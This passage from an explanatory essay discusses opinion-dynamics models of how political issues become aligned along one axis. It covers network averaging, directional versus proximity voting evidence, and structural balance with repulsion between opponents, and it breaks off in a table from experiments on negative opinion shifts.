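Comparing the networks reconciles the two results. If Anna and Carla also talk to each other, so that every agent gives a weight of 0.4 to its own opinion and 0.3 to each of the others, the eigenvalues become 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Every pattern of disagreement then shrinks at the same rate, and no second eigenvector stands out. After one round, Anna is at (+0.24, +0.06), Ben at (+0.24, −0.06) and Carla at (+0.12, 0). The three points form the same triangle as before at a tenth of the size. The correlation is still 0, and A is still 0.57.

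The simulations by Schweighofer and colleagues are close to this case because they pair agents at random from the whole population. When two agents move to their midpoint, the population loses some disagreement in the direction of the gap between them. The gaps between random pairs are proportional to the population's disagreement in each direction, so on average every direction loses the same fraction. If all pairs can interact and there is no noise, each meeting in a population of N agents removes on average 1/(N − 1) of the variance in every direction. After 60,000 meetings among 10,000 agents, about 0.25 per cent of the variance remains. Because A is a ratio of variances, it hardly changes in a population this large.

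A confidence bound complicates the calculation because it prevents some pairs from interacting. At the start, a bound of 0.5 excludes only about one pair in six, while a bound of 0.25 excludes about two in three, which is a good deal of structure. But this structure changes as opinions move, whereas the theorem requires people to keep listening to the same contacts. Distance is also measured the same way in every direction of the square, so the bound favours no particular axis.

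Real social networks resemble the chain more than the fully mixed population, because people mostly talk within families, workplaces and neighbourhoods. A network with two loosely connected communities has a second eigenvector that is positive in one and negative in the other, so the disagreement between the communities disappears last. If three communities are equally connected to one another, λ₂ and λ₃ are equal and two independent axes persist together. The theorem therefore predicts a single left–right axis only where one social division is deeper than all the others.

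### Alignment without polarisation

In the chain, the correlation approaches 1 while the spread falls from 0.53 to 0.01. Carla begins as a firm opponent of legal cannabis, but by the fifth round all three agents support it. Anna and Carla remain on opposite sides of the wealth tax, but so weakly that a survey would probably record everyone as neutral. The issues become aligned without polarisation because averaging can never move anyone outside the initial range of opinions.

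How quickly the disagreement shrinks depends on the network. When λ₂ is 0.7, it halves about every two rounds. If the network consists of two equal-sized communities whose members give 99 per cent of the weight to their own side, λ₂ is 0.98 and the disagreement between the communities takes about 34 rounds to halve. If a round stands for a month of conversation, an observer could mistake this disagreement for a permanent division.

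Random events can also keep the population from ever settling if they continually change each agent's opinion on each issue independently. When influence is mutual and equal, the long-run variance of a pattern with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/(1 − λ²). This gives about 2 for the slower pattern in the chain and 1 for the faster one, so the axis is only moderately clear. For the two communities it gives about 25, so their axis dominates, although its direction drifts as new events change which opinions go together. The amount of disagreement depends on the size of the disturbances, while averaging still pulls people together.

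A survey from France is evidence against the theorem as a description of a whole electorate. *Assessing the unidimensionality of political opinions* (2020) used a large set of answers on a wide range of issues, collected just before a presidential election, and found that opinions were far from lying along a single dimension. The paper calls this an indirect test of persuasion bias. It is indirect because people could double-count what they hear without their opinions aligning, since the theorem concerns late rounds on a fixed network with no new information, and an election campaign supplies new information daily. But if those conditions rarely hold, the theorem is also a poor explanation for whatever alignment does exist.

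### One distance for many issues

Another difficulty with the proximity rule is that it combines differences on all issues into a single distance. Schweighofer and colleagues doubt that this makes sense when two people nearly agree on one issue but are far apart on another.

With their original opinions, Anna and Ben differ by 0.6 on each of three issues, so their normalised distance is 0.30. Anna is equally far from a neighbour who shares her exact views on cannabis and nuclear power but stands at −0.84 on the wealth tax, which she mildly supports. Under any confidence bound, Anna treats the two men alike. She might talk happily to the neighbour about everything except tax, or refuse to talk to him because of it, but the distance cannot represent either possibility.

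The problem grows with the number of issues. At a bound of 0.25 and with 28 issues, two agents who agree on 27 of them always influence each other on the last, even if they hold opposite extremes on it. With this many issues, most pairs are also almost the same distance apart. If starting opinions have the same distribution as in the two-issue runs, the normalised distance between two agents is typically about 0.37, and roughly two thirds of pairs fall between 0.32 and 0.41. A bound of 0.25 allows about a third of pairs to interact when there are two issues, but fewer than one in a hundred when there are 28. With 28 issues, a bound of 0.5 allows nearly all pairs to interact. How tolerant a given bound makes agents therefore depends on how many issues the modeller includes. Splitting one issue into two similar questions also doubles its weight in the total.

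According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the evidence that people add up gaps in this way is rather weak, and critics say the Euclidean distance is popular in political science largely because its mathematics is convenient. Starnini and colleagues also call it tractable, and advise modellers to choose a measure based on how people perceive the issues and relate them to each other.

Other rules are possible, but each changes what the model can explain. The program could apply a separate bound to each issue, so that Anna and her neighbour influence each other on cannabis but not on tax. Opinions on each issue would then evolve almost independently, as in separate one-issue models. The program could instead require agents to be close on every issue, but then disagreement on one issue would end all influence between them, and with 28 issues hardly anyone would have a partner. Or it could give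 more weight to issues that people care about, which requires data on what those are.

All of these options measure only the size of a gap, but under a directional rule it matters whether the gap crosses the neutral point.

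## Influence between agents on the same side

Political scientists disagree about how voters judge candidates' positions. The proximity rule comes from the theory of proximity voting. Under the rival theory, directional voting, people prefer a candidate on their side of the issues, even if someone on the other side is closer. Schweighofer and colleagues use both theories as rules for how agents judge one another. In their model, an agent's judgement only determines who can influence it. They tried the directional rule because the proximity rule had failed to align opinions.

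### The directional theory of voting

Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, assume that most people have only a diffuse preference, of varying intensity, for a certain direction of policy. A voter may want the rich to pay more tax, and care a great deal about it, without having a particular rate in mind. A candidate who proposes a very small wealth tax has little appeal to her, because the proposal suggests a lack of commitment.

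Their scoring rule multiplies the voter's position v by the candidate's position c on each issue and adds up the products:

score = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + v_M c_M

Both positions are measured from a neutral point at zero. Their product is positive if voter and candidate are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides, and its size grows with the strength of either position. Even a voter with a mild opinion therefore prefers the candidate with the strongest position on her side. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, illustrate this with five American senators of the mid-1990s. Under the proximity theory, a voter slightly left of centre likes the moderate Olympia Snowe best and ranks Edward Kennedy, the most liberal of the five, fourth, whereas under the directional theory she ranks Kennedy first.

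Taken literally, the rule sets no limit on how extreme a candidate can be and still gain support, so Rabinowitz and Macdonald add a "region of acceptability" beyond which candidates lose support. Merrill and Grofman (1998), in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*, call this ad hoc. Nobody estimates the boundary from data, and support drops abruptly when a candidate crosses it. The boundary is also the same for all voters, although a socialist and a right-wing voter are unlikely to agree on which candidates are too extreme.

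The two theories have more in common than their descriptions suggest. On one issue, the usual proximity score is minus the squared distance, and

−(v − c)² = 2vc − c² − v²

The v² term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one a voter chooses. The remaining terms equal twice the directional score minus c², a penalty for the candidate's extremity. The theories therefore disagree about whether voters penalise a candidate for taking strong positions.

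### Equal distances, opposite directions

Schweighofer and colleagues use an example with three agents and two issues to explain why they changed the rule. The agents, here called Dora, Emil and Faye, are at (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1). Emil and Faye each differ from Dora by 0.2 on both issues, so both are √0.08, or about 0.28, away from her, and under a proximity rule they are equally similar to her. Yet Dora and Emil support both policies, Emil more firmly, while Faye opposes both.

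| | Distance from Dora | Angle to Dora's vector | Directional similarity | Rabinowitz–Macdonald score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 0.28 | 0° | 1 | +0.06 |
| Faye | 0.28 | 180° | 0 | −0.02 |

Directional similarity is the measure D from the pairwise comparison of agents, which equals 1 minus the angle between their opinions divided by 180 degrees. It separates Emil from Faye as sharply as possible. The Rabinowitz–Macdonald score also separates them, but it depends on how strong the opinions are, so a candidate with exactly Dora's opinions would score only 0.02 with her, a third of Emil's score.

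Because D depends only on the angle, the model is closer to the directional theory Matthews proposed in 1979. As Merrill and Grofman explain, Matthews divides the score by the lengths of both vectors. This leaves the cosine of the angle between them and removes intensity from the comparison. Schweighofer and colleagues use the angle instead of its cosine because their agents respond to one another by rotating their opinion vectors.

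### How two agents influence each other

On cannabis and the wealth tax, Anna is at (+0.8, +0.2) and Ben at (+0.2, −0.4). A meeting between them has three steps:

1. The program finds the direction of each vector. Measured from the axis for supporting cannabis, Anna's is at +14 degrees and Ben's at −63 degrees. They are 77 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.57.
2. It compares the similarity with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, agents influence each other if their vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, so Anna and Ben do.
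3. Without noise, it rotates both vectors to the direction halfway between them, here −25 degrees, and keeps their lengths. Anna moves to (+0.75, −0.34) and Ben to (+0.41, −0.19).

Under the proximity rule, Anna and Ben would both have moved to (+0.5, −0.1). After the rotation, their opinions point in the same direction, but Anna's are still nearly twice as strong as Ben's. The procedure is the same with more than two issues, because any two vectors lie in a common plane and the program rotates them within it.

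Rotation has some odd consequences. Anna began as a mild supporter of the wealth tax, but after one conversation with an opponent, she opposes it more strongly than he now does. Ben's support for cannabis has doubled. Because a vector's length cannot change, an agent that becomes more neutral on one issue must become more extreme on another. An agent at (+1, +1) that rotated to the cannabis axis would end up at +1.41, outside the scale.

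The threshold can also differ between agents. Schweighofer and colleagues set it equal to an agent's affective involvement, reasoning that people with strong feelings about politics tolerate less disagreement. If Anna's threshold were 0.7 and Ben's 0.5, he would turn towards her, but she would not move.

### Two camps on one axis

In their main two-issue test, Schweighofer and colleagues gave all 2,500 agents a threshold of 0.5 and left out noise. Early in the run, the agents' vectors pointed in all directions and the histogram of D was almost flat. By 100,000 meetings, or 80 per agent, nearly all the vectors lay along a single line. The agents had split between its two ends, the histogram had two peaks, and global alignment was close to 1. No rule specifies this line, so the ideological dimension emerged from the interactions.

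The agents did not become more extreme, because rotation preserves the length of every vector. Moderates joined a camp but remained moderate. The result is alignment and two opposed camps without hyperpolarisation.

Why two camps, and not one or five? By chance, some directions are slightly more crowded than others at the start, and agents nearby turn towards the crowd. Suppose that agents influence each other up to an angle α, in radians, and that the population is large and almost evenly spread. A pattern of n equally spaced crowds then grows at the rate

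g(n) = [(8/n) sin(nα/2) − 2α − (2/n) sin(nα)] / 2π

for every meeting per agent. The first term counts agents who arrive in the crowded directions, and the other two count those who leave. At a threshold of 0.5, α is π/2. A single crowd grows by about 8 per cent per meeting and a pair of opposite crowds by about 14 per cent, while patterns with three or more crowds shrink. The pair therefore usually wins. Among 2,500 agents, chance differences in crowding are around 2 per cent, and at 14 per cent per meeting they take about 30 meetings per agent to become large, which fits the pace of the simulation.

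The same formula shows that two opposite crowds grow fastest only for thresholds between about 0.42 and 0.65. Below that range a single crowd grows fastest, and above it three or more do. Schweighofer and colleagues likewise found that lowering the threshold led to consensus, as did adding noise. Giving agents a wider range of thresholds also led to consensus, because those with low thresholds could still move towards the rest.

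The camps end up nearly opposite because of how they grow out of an even spread. The rule itself doesn't push them into exactly opposite directions, since two camps 120 degrees apart would ignore each other just as completely. A population that started differently might settle at another angle.

### Why the result disappears with 28 issues

With 28 issues, unlike with two, most agents start nearly at right angles to one another, so close allies and clear opponents are rare.

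The cosine of the angle between two opinion vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is calculated by rescaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying their entries issue by issue and adding up the M products. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/M, and each squared product averages 1/M². Because opinions start out independent and symmetric around zero, the products average zero and are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is therefore M × 1/M², or 1/M, and its standard deviation is 1/√M. When M is large, few pairs of vectors therefore start out closely aligned or opposed.

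The table shows the consequences for vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, which is approximately true of the starting opinions.

| | 2 issues | 3 issues | 28 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Pairs less than 45° apart | 25% | 15% | 0.001% |
| Pairs similar enough at a threshold of 0.4 | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Pairs similar enough at a threshold of 0.6 | 40% | 35% | 5% |

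With 2,500 agents and 28 issues, only about 30 of the 3.1 million pairs start less than 45 degrees apart, so the threshold has an almost all-or-nothing effect. Schweighofer and colleagues found that two camps did not form when the threshold was well below or well above 0.5. Well below 0.5, most agents could influence one another and reached near-perfect consensus. Well above it, most could not, and similarities stayed close to their starting values.

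A threshold of exactly 0.5 does not solve the problem. In two dimensions, at most three camps can all lie more than 90 degrees from one another, which leaves few alternatives to a single axis. In 28 dimensions, up to 29 camps can.

In an earlier version of the paper, Schweighofer and colleagues considered drawing extreme opinions more often, so that more agents would begin as allies or opponents, but thought this hard to justify. It would not have helped much, because the 1/√M result holds for any opinions drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, even if every opinion starts at −1 or +1. To widen the spread of angles, the modeller would have to correlate the starting opinions, which would build in the alignment that the model is meant to explain. Schweighofer and colleagues instead added repulsion between opponents when they meet.

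### The neutral point and the strength of opinions

A proximity rule needs no neutral point, because shifting everyone's score on an issue by the same amount leaves all distances unchanged. The shift can change directions, however. Suppose the wording of two survey questions makes agreement so easy that an answer of +0.2 expresses indifference. Subtracting 0.2 from every answer puts Dora at (−0.1, −0.1), Emil at (+0.1, +0.1) and Faye at (−0.3, −0.3). Without anyone changing their mind, Faye has become Dora's perfect ally and Emil her complete opponent.

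Some issues, such as whether to legalise cannabis, have an obvious neutral point because people can be for, against or undecided. The neutral point is less obvious for the rate of a wealth tax, where neutrality could mean indifference, satisfaction with the present rate, or a preference for a rate halfway along the scale. Directional theorists also disagree about where the neutral point lies. Rabinowitz and Macdonald place it where a person is indifferent between the two sides, and Matthews places it at current policy.

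Near the neutral point, where D is unreliable, ignoring the strength of opinions also distorts who influences whom. An agent at (0.01, 0.01) treats an agent with extreme opinions at (1, 1) as identical to itself and a nearly indifferent agent at (−0.01, −0.01) as its exact opposite. Rabinowitz and Macdonald's score avoids this because the product is close to zero for both pairs. With a single issue, the model's rule reduces opinions to yes or no, and since agents cannot change the length of their vectors, those on the same side cannot influence each other.

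### Why surveys could not settle the question

If voters do not judge candidates by direction, the case for modelling agents who judge each other that way is weaker. The link is indirect, since a person might vote for the nearest candidate but take her opinions from passionate friends. Still, the main justification for the model's measures of similarity comes from the voting theories, which researchers have tested extensively.

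Lewis and King argue that surveys had failed to decide between them. They reanalysed a Norwegian election study from 1989, in which about 2,200 people rated seven parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Respondents also placed themselves and the parties on six scales: left–right, agriculture, the environment, immigration, alcohol and health. For each scale, Lewis and King estimated three coefficients in the equation

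rating = α − β_v v² − β_c c² + β₂(2vc)

Proximity theory requires the coefficients β_v, β_c and β₂ to be equal and positive. Directional theory requires β₂ to be positive and the other two to be zero. On the left–right scale, the estimates were −0.15 for β_v, 0.32 for β_c and 0.64 for β₂, which fits neither theory. Respondents penalised extreme parties, as proximity theory predicts, but less than it requires.

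Researchers on each side had nevertheless found support for their own theory in these data. Macdonald, Rabinowitz and Listhaug suspected that people place the parties they like closer to themselves than those parties really are. They therefore replaced each respondent's placement of a party with the average placement, and gave each party its own constant to account for its general popularity. But c² is then the same for all respondents, so the party's constant absorbs it and β_c, the coefficient that counted against directional theory, cannot be estimated. With these corrections, the directional model explained 36 per cent of the variation in ratings and the proximity model 29 per cent.

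Westholm, who defended proximity theory, was concerned that people use the rating scale differently, so he gave each respondent a constant. This constant absorbs v², which removes the evidence against proximity theory. Under his approach, the proximity model explained 47 per cent and the directional model 43 per cent. Lewis and King considered both concerns reasonable, but the data did not allow both corrections at once.

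*The proximity and the directional theories of issue voting*, a comparison of American and German surveys, concluded that Rabinowitz and his co-authors measured party positions in a way that biases results towards directional theory. Other researchers tried a rule that mixes the two theories. According to Merrill and Grofman, everyone except Rabinowitz and Macdonald found that proximity made a significant contribution.

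### Experiments with invented candidates

Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, ran an experiment in an internet survey of American adults, which let them choose the candidates' positions and remove charisma, party and reputation. Respondents placed their view of federal health care policy on a scale from −5 to +5, then chose between candidates "A" and "B", whose positions appeared on the same scale.

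The candidates' positions depended on the respondent's own answer, so that the theories would often predict different choices. The predictions differ when the voter is between the neutral point and the midpoint of the two candidates. For example, a voter at +1 is closer to a candidate at −1 than to one at +5, but only the candidate at +5 is on her side of the neutral point. On the usual seven-point survey scale, only 2 of 196 possible arrangements of a voter and two candidates give a strong test of this kind.

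Tomz and Van Houweling tested a third theory, discounting, in which voters expect winners to move policy only part of the way toward their position. A discounting voter may support a candidate more extreme than herself to get the moderate change she wants. Researchers who don't account for discounting could mistake such votes for directional ones.

The experiment yielded 1,045 informative choices. When directional theory alone favoured a candidate, 25.7 per cent of respondents chose that candidate. But some of them had simply made a mistake, because even when all three theories favoured the same candidate, 15.5 per cent chose the other one. Mistakes can go in either direction, so the corrected share of directional voters is

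(0.2567 − 0.1552) / (1 − 2 × 0.1552) ≈ 0.147

Tomz and Van Houweling used the same method to estimate that 57.7 per cent of people vote by proximity, 27.6 per cent by discounting and 14.7 per cent by direction.

Directional voting was much more common among strong partisans (an estimated 25.2 per cent) than among independents (2.9 per cent), and among people without a college degree (18.6 per cent) than among graduates (8.5 per cent). A directional rule is therefore most plausible for strong partisans, though even most of them did not follow it. The experiment covered one issue, and Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that directional voting may be more common on moral questions that people see as having two sides. The experiment also could not test whether people compare directions across many issues at once, as the agents do.

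Other experiments favour proximity too. Paolino and Lacy showed fictitious candidates to randomly assigned participants in *Testing proximity versus directional voting using experiments*, and found reasonably strong support for proximity theory but little for directional theory. Claassen ran further experiments in *Ideology and Evaluation in an Experimental Setting* and *Direction Versus Proximity* (2009), the second of which covered new policy areas such as military spending. Artiga González and Granic (2019) review this work in *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions* and report that proximity generally outweighed other considerations, though how much depended on the policy and the voters.

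They also objected to it because showing candidates as points on a line may itself encourage people to think about distance. In their own experiment, with 401 American participants, each of three candidates instead made five written statements about economic policy. Each participant's favourite then dropped out, and between 72 and 76 per cent of participants voted for whichever remaining candidate was nearer. This supports proximity voting without relying on numbered scales, but it is weaker evidence against directional voting. Someone slightly left of centre whose centrist favourite has withdrawn would choose the left-wing candidate over the right-wing one under either theory.

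The wording of a question can also change which rule people use. In *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models*, Kropko and Banda report a survey experiment in which describing a scale as a range of policies encouraged proximity voting, while describing it as strength of support for one side encouraged directional voting. If conversations have the same effect, people might respond to distance when they discuss tax rates and to direction when they argue about whether the rich pay enough, and a model with one fixed rule could not represent that change.

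Bølstad and Dinas propose that voters divide parties into two sides at the ideological centre and favour those on their own side by more than distance alone would explain. Voters use distance mainly to choose among the parties on that side. An agent built on this theory would prefer Emil to Faye, as in the directional model, but would prefer someone with exactly Dora's views to either.

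## Repulsion between opponents and the rise of one axis

With 28 issues, the directional rule could not split a population into two camps, because almost every pair of agents began close to a right angle. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore changed how agents respond to disagreement in their third model. Agents who agree on most issues still move closer together, but those who disagree on most issues move further apart and give up even the views they share. This model produces a single ideological dimension with 28 issues. Its weak point is the repulsion, since experiments have found little sign that people move away from those they disagree with.

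### Dissonance and balance

The model combines two psychological theories. One is cognitive dissonance theory, which concerns contradictions among a person's beliefs. A smoker who believes that smoking kills might quit or decide that the danger is exaggerated.

Structural balance theory concerns relations between people. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that two people form a friendly tie if they share an attitude towards some third thing, and a hostile one if their attitudes differ. Cartwright and Harary later restated this idea in terms of signs (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026, *Structural balance in complex networks*). Each friendship among three people counts as +1 and each hostile relation as −1, and the triad is balanced if the product of the three numbers is +1. Three friends are balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy. If Anna likes both Ben and Carla,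 who detest each other, the product is −1. According to the theory, either Ben and Carla should then make up, or Anna should fall out with one of them.

If everyone has a relation with everyone else and all triads are balanced, the population must be either a single group of friends or two groups that are friendly within themselves and hostile to each other. To see why, we can put Anna and her friends in one group and her enemies in the other. Any two of her friends must like each other, or their triad with Anna would have a product of −1. For the same reason, any two of her enemies must like each other, and each of her friends must be hostile to each of her enemies.

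### The argument with three issues

Schweighofer and colleagues put an issue in the place of the third person. Support for the issue counts as +1 and opposition as −1. Their argument has three premises:

1. Two people who agree on most issues have a positive relation, and two who disagree on most have a negative one.
2. People find it unpleasant to disagree with someone they like, or to agree with someone they dislike.
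3. They remove the unpleasantness by changing an opinion.

The signs of Anna's and Ben's original opinions illustrate the first half of the argument, and a new agent, Gerd, illustrates the second.

| | Cannabis | Nuclear power | Wealth tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | + | − | + |
| Ben | + | − | − |
| Gerd | − | + | + |

Anna and Ben agree on cannabis and nuclear power, so their relation is positive. They disagree on the wealth tax, so the product is (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1. One of them therefore adopts the other's view, and they end up agreeing on everything.

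Anna and Gerd disagree on cannabis and nuclear power, so their relation is negative. Both support the wealth tax, so the product of their relation and their two opinions on the tax is (−1)(+1)(+1) = −1. One of them then turns against the tax because the other supports it, and they end up disagreeing on all three issues.

If every triad of two people and an issue is balanced, then two people who agree on one issue must agree on all of them, because their relation has the same sign in every triad. The population can then contain at most two sets of opinions, each the opposite of the other, so the issues are completely aligned, however many there are.

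The premises are open to question. People like or dislike each other for many reasons besides politics, and some issues matter to them more than others. The third premise is more plausible than it may seem. If Anna resolved the conflict over the wealth tax by coming to dislike Ben, she would agree on two issues with someone she disliked, so changing one opinion is simpler. But she could also avoid him, as in models with a confidence bound, or put up with the disagreement. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence for balance is strongest for individual triads and weakest for whole networks, but the model is meant to explain a split across a whole population.

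### How far the agents turn

The model still compares the angles of opinion vectors and rotates them, but it has no threshold. If Δφ is the angle between two agents, each turns towards the other by ω · Δφ, where

ω = ½ sin(2Δφ)

The weight ω is positive below 90 degrees, so agents attract, and negative above 90 degrees, so they repel. It is zero at 90 degrees, and at 0 and 180 degrees, where the agents already agree or disagree completely. It is strongest at 45 and 135 degrees. Schweighofer and colleagues reason that agents at these angles have both a clear relation and enough inconsistent opinions left to change.

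The paper also says that the angle between two agents shows precisely whether they agree on most issues, which is true only if all opinions are equally strong. For example, agents at (+0.1, +0.1, +1) and (+0.1, +0.1, −1) agree on two of three issues but are 164 degrees apart, so the model treats them as opponents.

The following three cases involve two issues, cannabis and the wealth tax. In each, one agent is at (+0.5, 0), meaning it supports legal cannabis and has no view on the tax.

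- **Attraction.** The other agent is at (+0.4, +0.4), 45 degrees away, so the weight is ½. Each turns 22.5 degrees towards the other, to (+0.46, +0.19) and (+0.52, +0.22). They now point the same way.
- **No influence.** The other agent is at (0, +0.5), 90 degrees away. The weight is 0, and neither moves.
- **Repulsion.** The other agent is at (−0.4, +0.4), 135 degrees away, so the weight is −½. If each turns 22.5 degrees away from the other, they move to (+0.46, −0.19) and (−0.52, +0.22), which are exact opposites. The first agent now opposes the wealth tax because an opponent of legal cannabis supports it.

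The paper's text gives the turn in the last case as 22.5 degrees (π/8), but the formula gives 67.5 degrees (3π/8), which is half of 135 degrees. Both the preprint and the published article contain this contradiction.

The text must be right about what the model is meant to do. Under the formula, the two agents would turn past complete opposition and end up only 90 degrees apart, at (+0.19, −0.46) and (−0.52, −0.22), with both opposing the wealth tax. Yet Schweighofer and colleagues state that agents more than 90 degrees apart always move further apart. The formula would also break up opposed camps, since two agents 170 degrees apart would end up 132 degrees apart. The program therefore probably did not follow the formula as printed. A turn of (π/8) sin(2Δφ) gives the figures in the text for all three cases.

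### The run with 28 issues

Schweighofer and colleagues gave 2,500 agents random opinions on 28 issues, drawn as before. They included noise and let affective involvement differ widely between agents. In this model, involvement makes an agent's opinions less subject to random change, instead of setting a threshold as it did earlier. They later varied this effect systematically.

After 500,000 meetings, the distribution of similarities between agents had two peaks instead of a single narrow one, with about as many very similar pairs as very dissimilar ones. The agents had lined up along one axis and split between its two ends. Global alignment, A, settled near 0.6 after about 400,000 meetings, or 320 per agent, meaning that the main axis accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. The rest was spread over 27 other directions, so the main axis had about 40 times as much variation as the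 average for those directions.

Noise kept A from rising further, but it did not lead to consensus, as it had under the directional rule without repulsion. As in the two-issue run, the camps were not hyperpolarised, since agents only rotate their opinions. (The same researchers' weighted balance theory also allows the strength of opinions to change.)

### Why one axis wins

The full model is hard to analyse, but a simplified version shows why a single axis emerges. Suppose that every opinion vector has length 1, that there is no noise, and that in each meeting only one agent moves, by a small step. This rule comes from Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*. An agent with opinions u that hears opinions v moves to

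u + η(u·v)v

and then rescales the result to length 1. The small number η sets the size of the step. The product u·v is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is positive for allies and negative for opponents. For small steps, the agent turns by (η/2) sin(2Δφ), which has the same shape as the turn in the 28-issue model.

Rescaling removes the part of the step that would have made u longer, so the change in u is approximately

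η[(u·v)v − (u·v)²u]

To find the average effect of meeting a random member of the population, write (u·v)v as (vvᵀ)u. Here vvᵀ is a table with one row and one column per issue, containing the products of v's opinions on each pair of issues. Let Q be the average of these tables over the population. The average change is then

η[Qu − (u·Qu)u]

Q resembles the covariance matrix in principal component analysis, except that it measures opinions from the neutral point rather than the population's average. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue (q₁, q₂ and so on, in descending order) is the share of the population's squared opinions that lies along the corresponding eigenvector, so the eigenvalues add up to 1.

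Now split an agent's vector into its parts along these directions. On average, each meeting changes the part uₖ by

η(qₖ − s)uₖ

where s = u·Qu is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how far the agent's own opinions lie along each direction. No average can exceed the largest value, so the part along the leading direction grows (or, at a tie, stays the same), while the part along the weakest direction shrinks. Growth also preserves the sign. An agent that starts on the positive side of the leading direction turns towards its positive end, and one that starts on the negative side turns towards the opposite end.

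For example, suppose two directions have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and an agent's vector is (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees from the leading direction. Then s is 0.45, and the average change is η(0.075, −0.043). With η = 0.1, the agent turns about half a degree towards the leading direction. An agent at (−0.5, 0.87) turns by the same amount towards the opposite end of that axis.

As the agents turn, the leading direction's share increases, which makes them turn faster. Simple averaging in a fully mixed population lacks this feedback, so it selects no axis.

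The feedback needs only a small initial advantage. With 28 issues, an even split would give each direction 3.6 per cent. Chance differences among 2,500 agents raise the leading direction's share to about 4.3 per cent, but the next one starts at about 4.2 per cent. This small gap helps explain why a clear axis takes so long to appear. The starting opinions and the order of meetings determine which issues end up together, so another run would combine them differently.

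### What mathematicians have proved

Agents in this model could stop moving before reaching a single axis. If half the population cares only about cannabis and the other half only about the wealth tax, every vector in one half is at right angles to every vector in the other. The two halves then never influence each other, and each keeps its own axis.

In *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) proved that all agents end up on one line with probability 1, whatever the number of issues, unless the starting population divides into groups at exact right angles to each other. Their proof covers steps of any size, and the hard part was showing that a population cannot remain stuck in groups at almost right angles. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (Alidou, Baligács and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which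 100 agents with opinions on four issues started in such groups and still formed a single axis.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. It also requires that any agent can influence any other, so it does not cover social networks, where most people never meet. It counts consensus as a single axis with everyone at the same end, and consensus follows if all agents start close enough together that nobody is repelled. In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021), Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos identified a related model that provably reaches only a weaker form of polarisation, although the strong form held in many variants.

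This mechanism can work even if people never talk to one another. In the original model by Hązła and colleagues, campaigns and advertisers send the same messages to everyone, and agents turn towards or away from each message. If both the messages and the starting opinions are random, two opposed camps of roughly equal size still form, though their axis keeps moving. An advertisement that links a new product to one political issue can also divide people over the product, even though nobody had an opinion about it before. Two camps on one axis are therefore not evidence that people repel each other in conversation.

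### Why the two camps are equal

In the simplified rule, v and −v have the same effect because the two minus signs in (u·v)v cancel. An agent turns as far towards an ally as it would turn away from that ally's exact opposite. So if one agent starts with all its opinions reversed, and the meetings take place in the same order, every other agent ends up where it would have otherwise. The reversed agent follows the mirror image of its original path and joins the other camp.

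If a run ends with two camps of 1,250 agents each, reversing the starting opinions of 500 members of one camp and repeating the same meetings will produce camps of 750 and 1,750 on the same axis. If the starting opinions of all 1,250 members of that camp are reversed, the population will reach consensus.

In the simulations by Schweighofer and colleagues, starting opinions are symmetric around the neutral point. Each agent is as likely to start with a given set of opinions as with its opposite, so its camp is like the toss of a coin. With 2,500 agents and no noise, each camp would have about 1,200 to 1,300 members in 95 per cent of runs. Schweighofer and colleagues count two camps of nearly equal size among the facts to explain, but the equality comes from the symmetric start, not from repulsion. If most agents began with similar leanings, the same rule could produce a large majority.

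This argument requires attraction and repulsion to be equally strong. Alidou and colleagues (2024) also tested a rule in which attraction was nine times as strong as repulsion. In 1,000 runs with 100 agents and four issues, each camp still typically contained about half the agents. Repulsion can therefore be much weaker than attraction and still keep two camps apart, at least with so few issues.

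### Do people move away from opponents?

Evidence for repulsion goes back to the 1950s. In an experiment on alcohol prohibition, people who heard a position they fundamentally disagreed with moved away from it. Psychologists called this a contrast effect, and later a boomerang effect. Schweighofer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which partisan voters shifted against a policy after learning that leaders of the opposing party supported it.

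Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, point out several problems with earlier studies. Some showed participants the views of both their own group and an opposing group, so a participant who moved away from the opponents may have been moving towards more extreme members of their own group. Some field studies lasted long enough for general changes in opinion to affect the results, and others could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of dislike.

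To avoid these problems, Takács and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen. In the first, 89 students gave opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one of the issues, with no other information about that person, and gave their own opinion again. This produced 617 observations.

Participants moved further towards the other person the more they disagreed, so great disagreement did not lead to repulsion. According to the fitted equation, someone who disagreed by 60 points moved about 13 points closer on average. Participants who agreed exactly with the other person moved about 4 points away, but any change from exact agreement is a move away.

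The second experiment tested whether disliking someone would push people's opinions away from that person's. In 850 interactions, 100 participants exchanged opinions with a partner in real time. In some rounds, the researchers tried to make participants dislike their partner, for example by revealing that the partner had betrayed them in a game or sent an insulting message. The table shows how participants responded to the partner's opinion.

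| | Ordinary partner | Unpopular partner |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the partner | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not move | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

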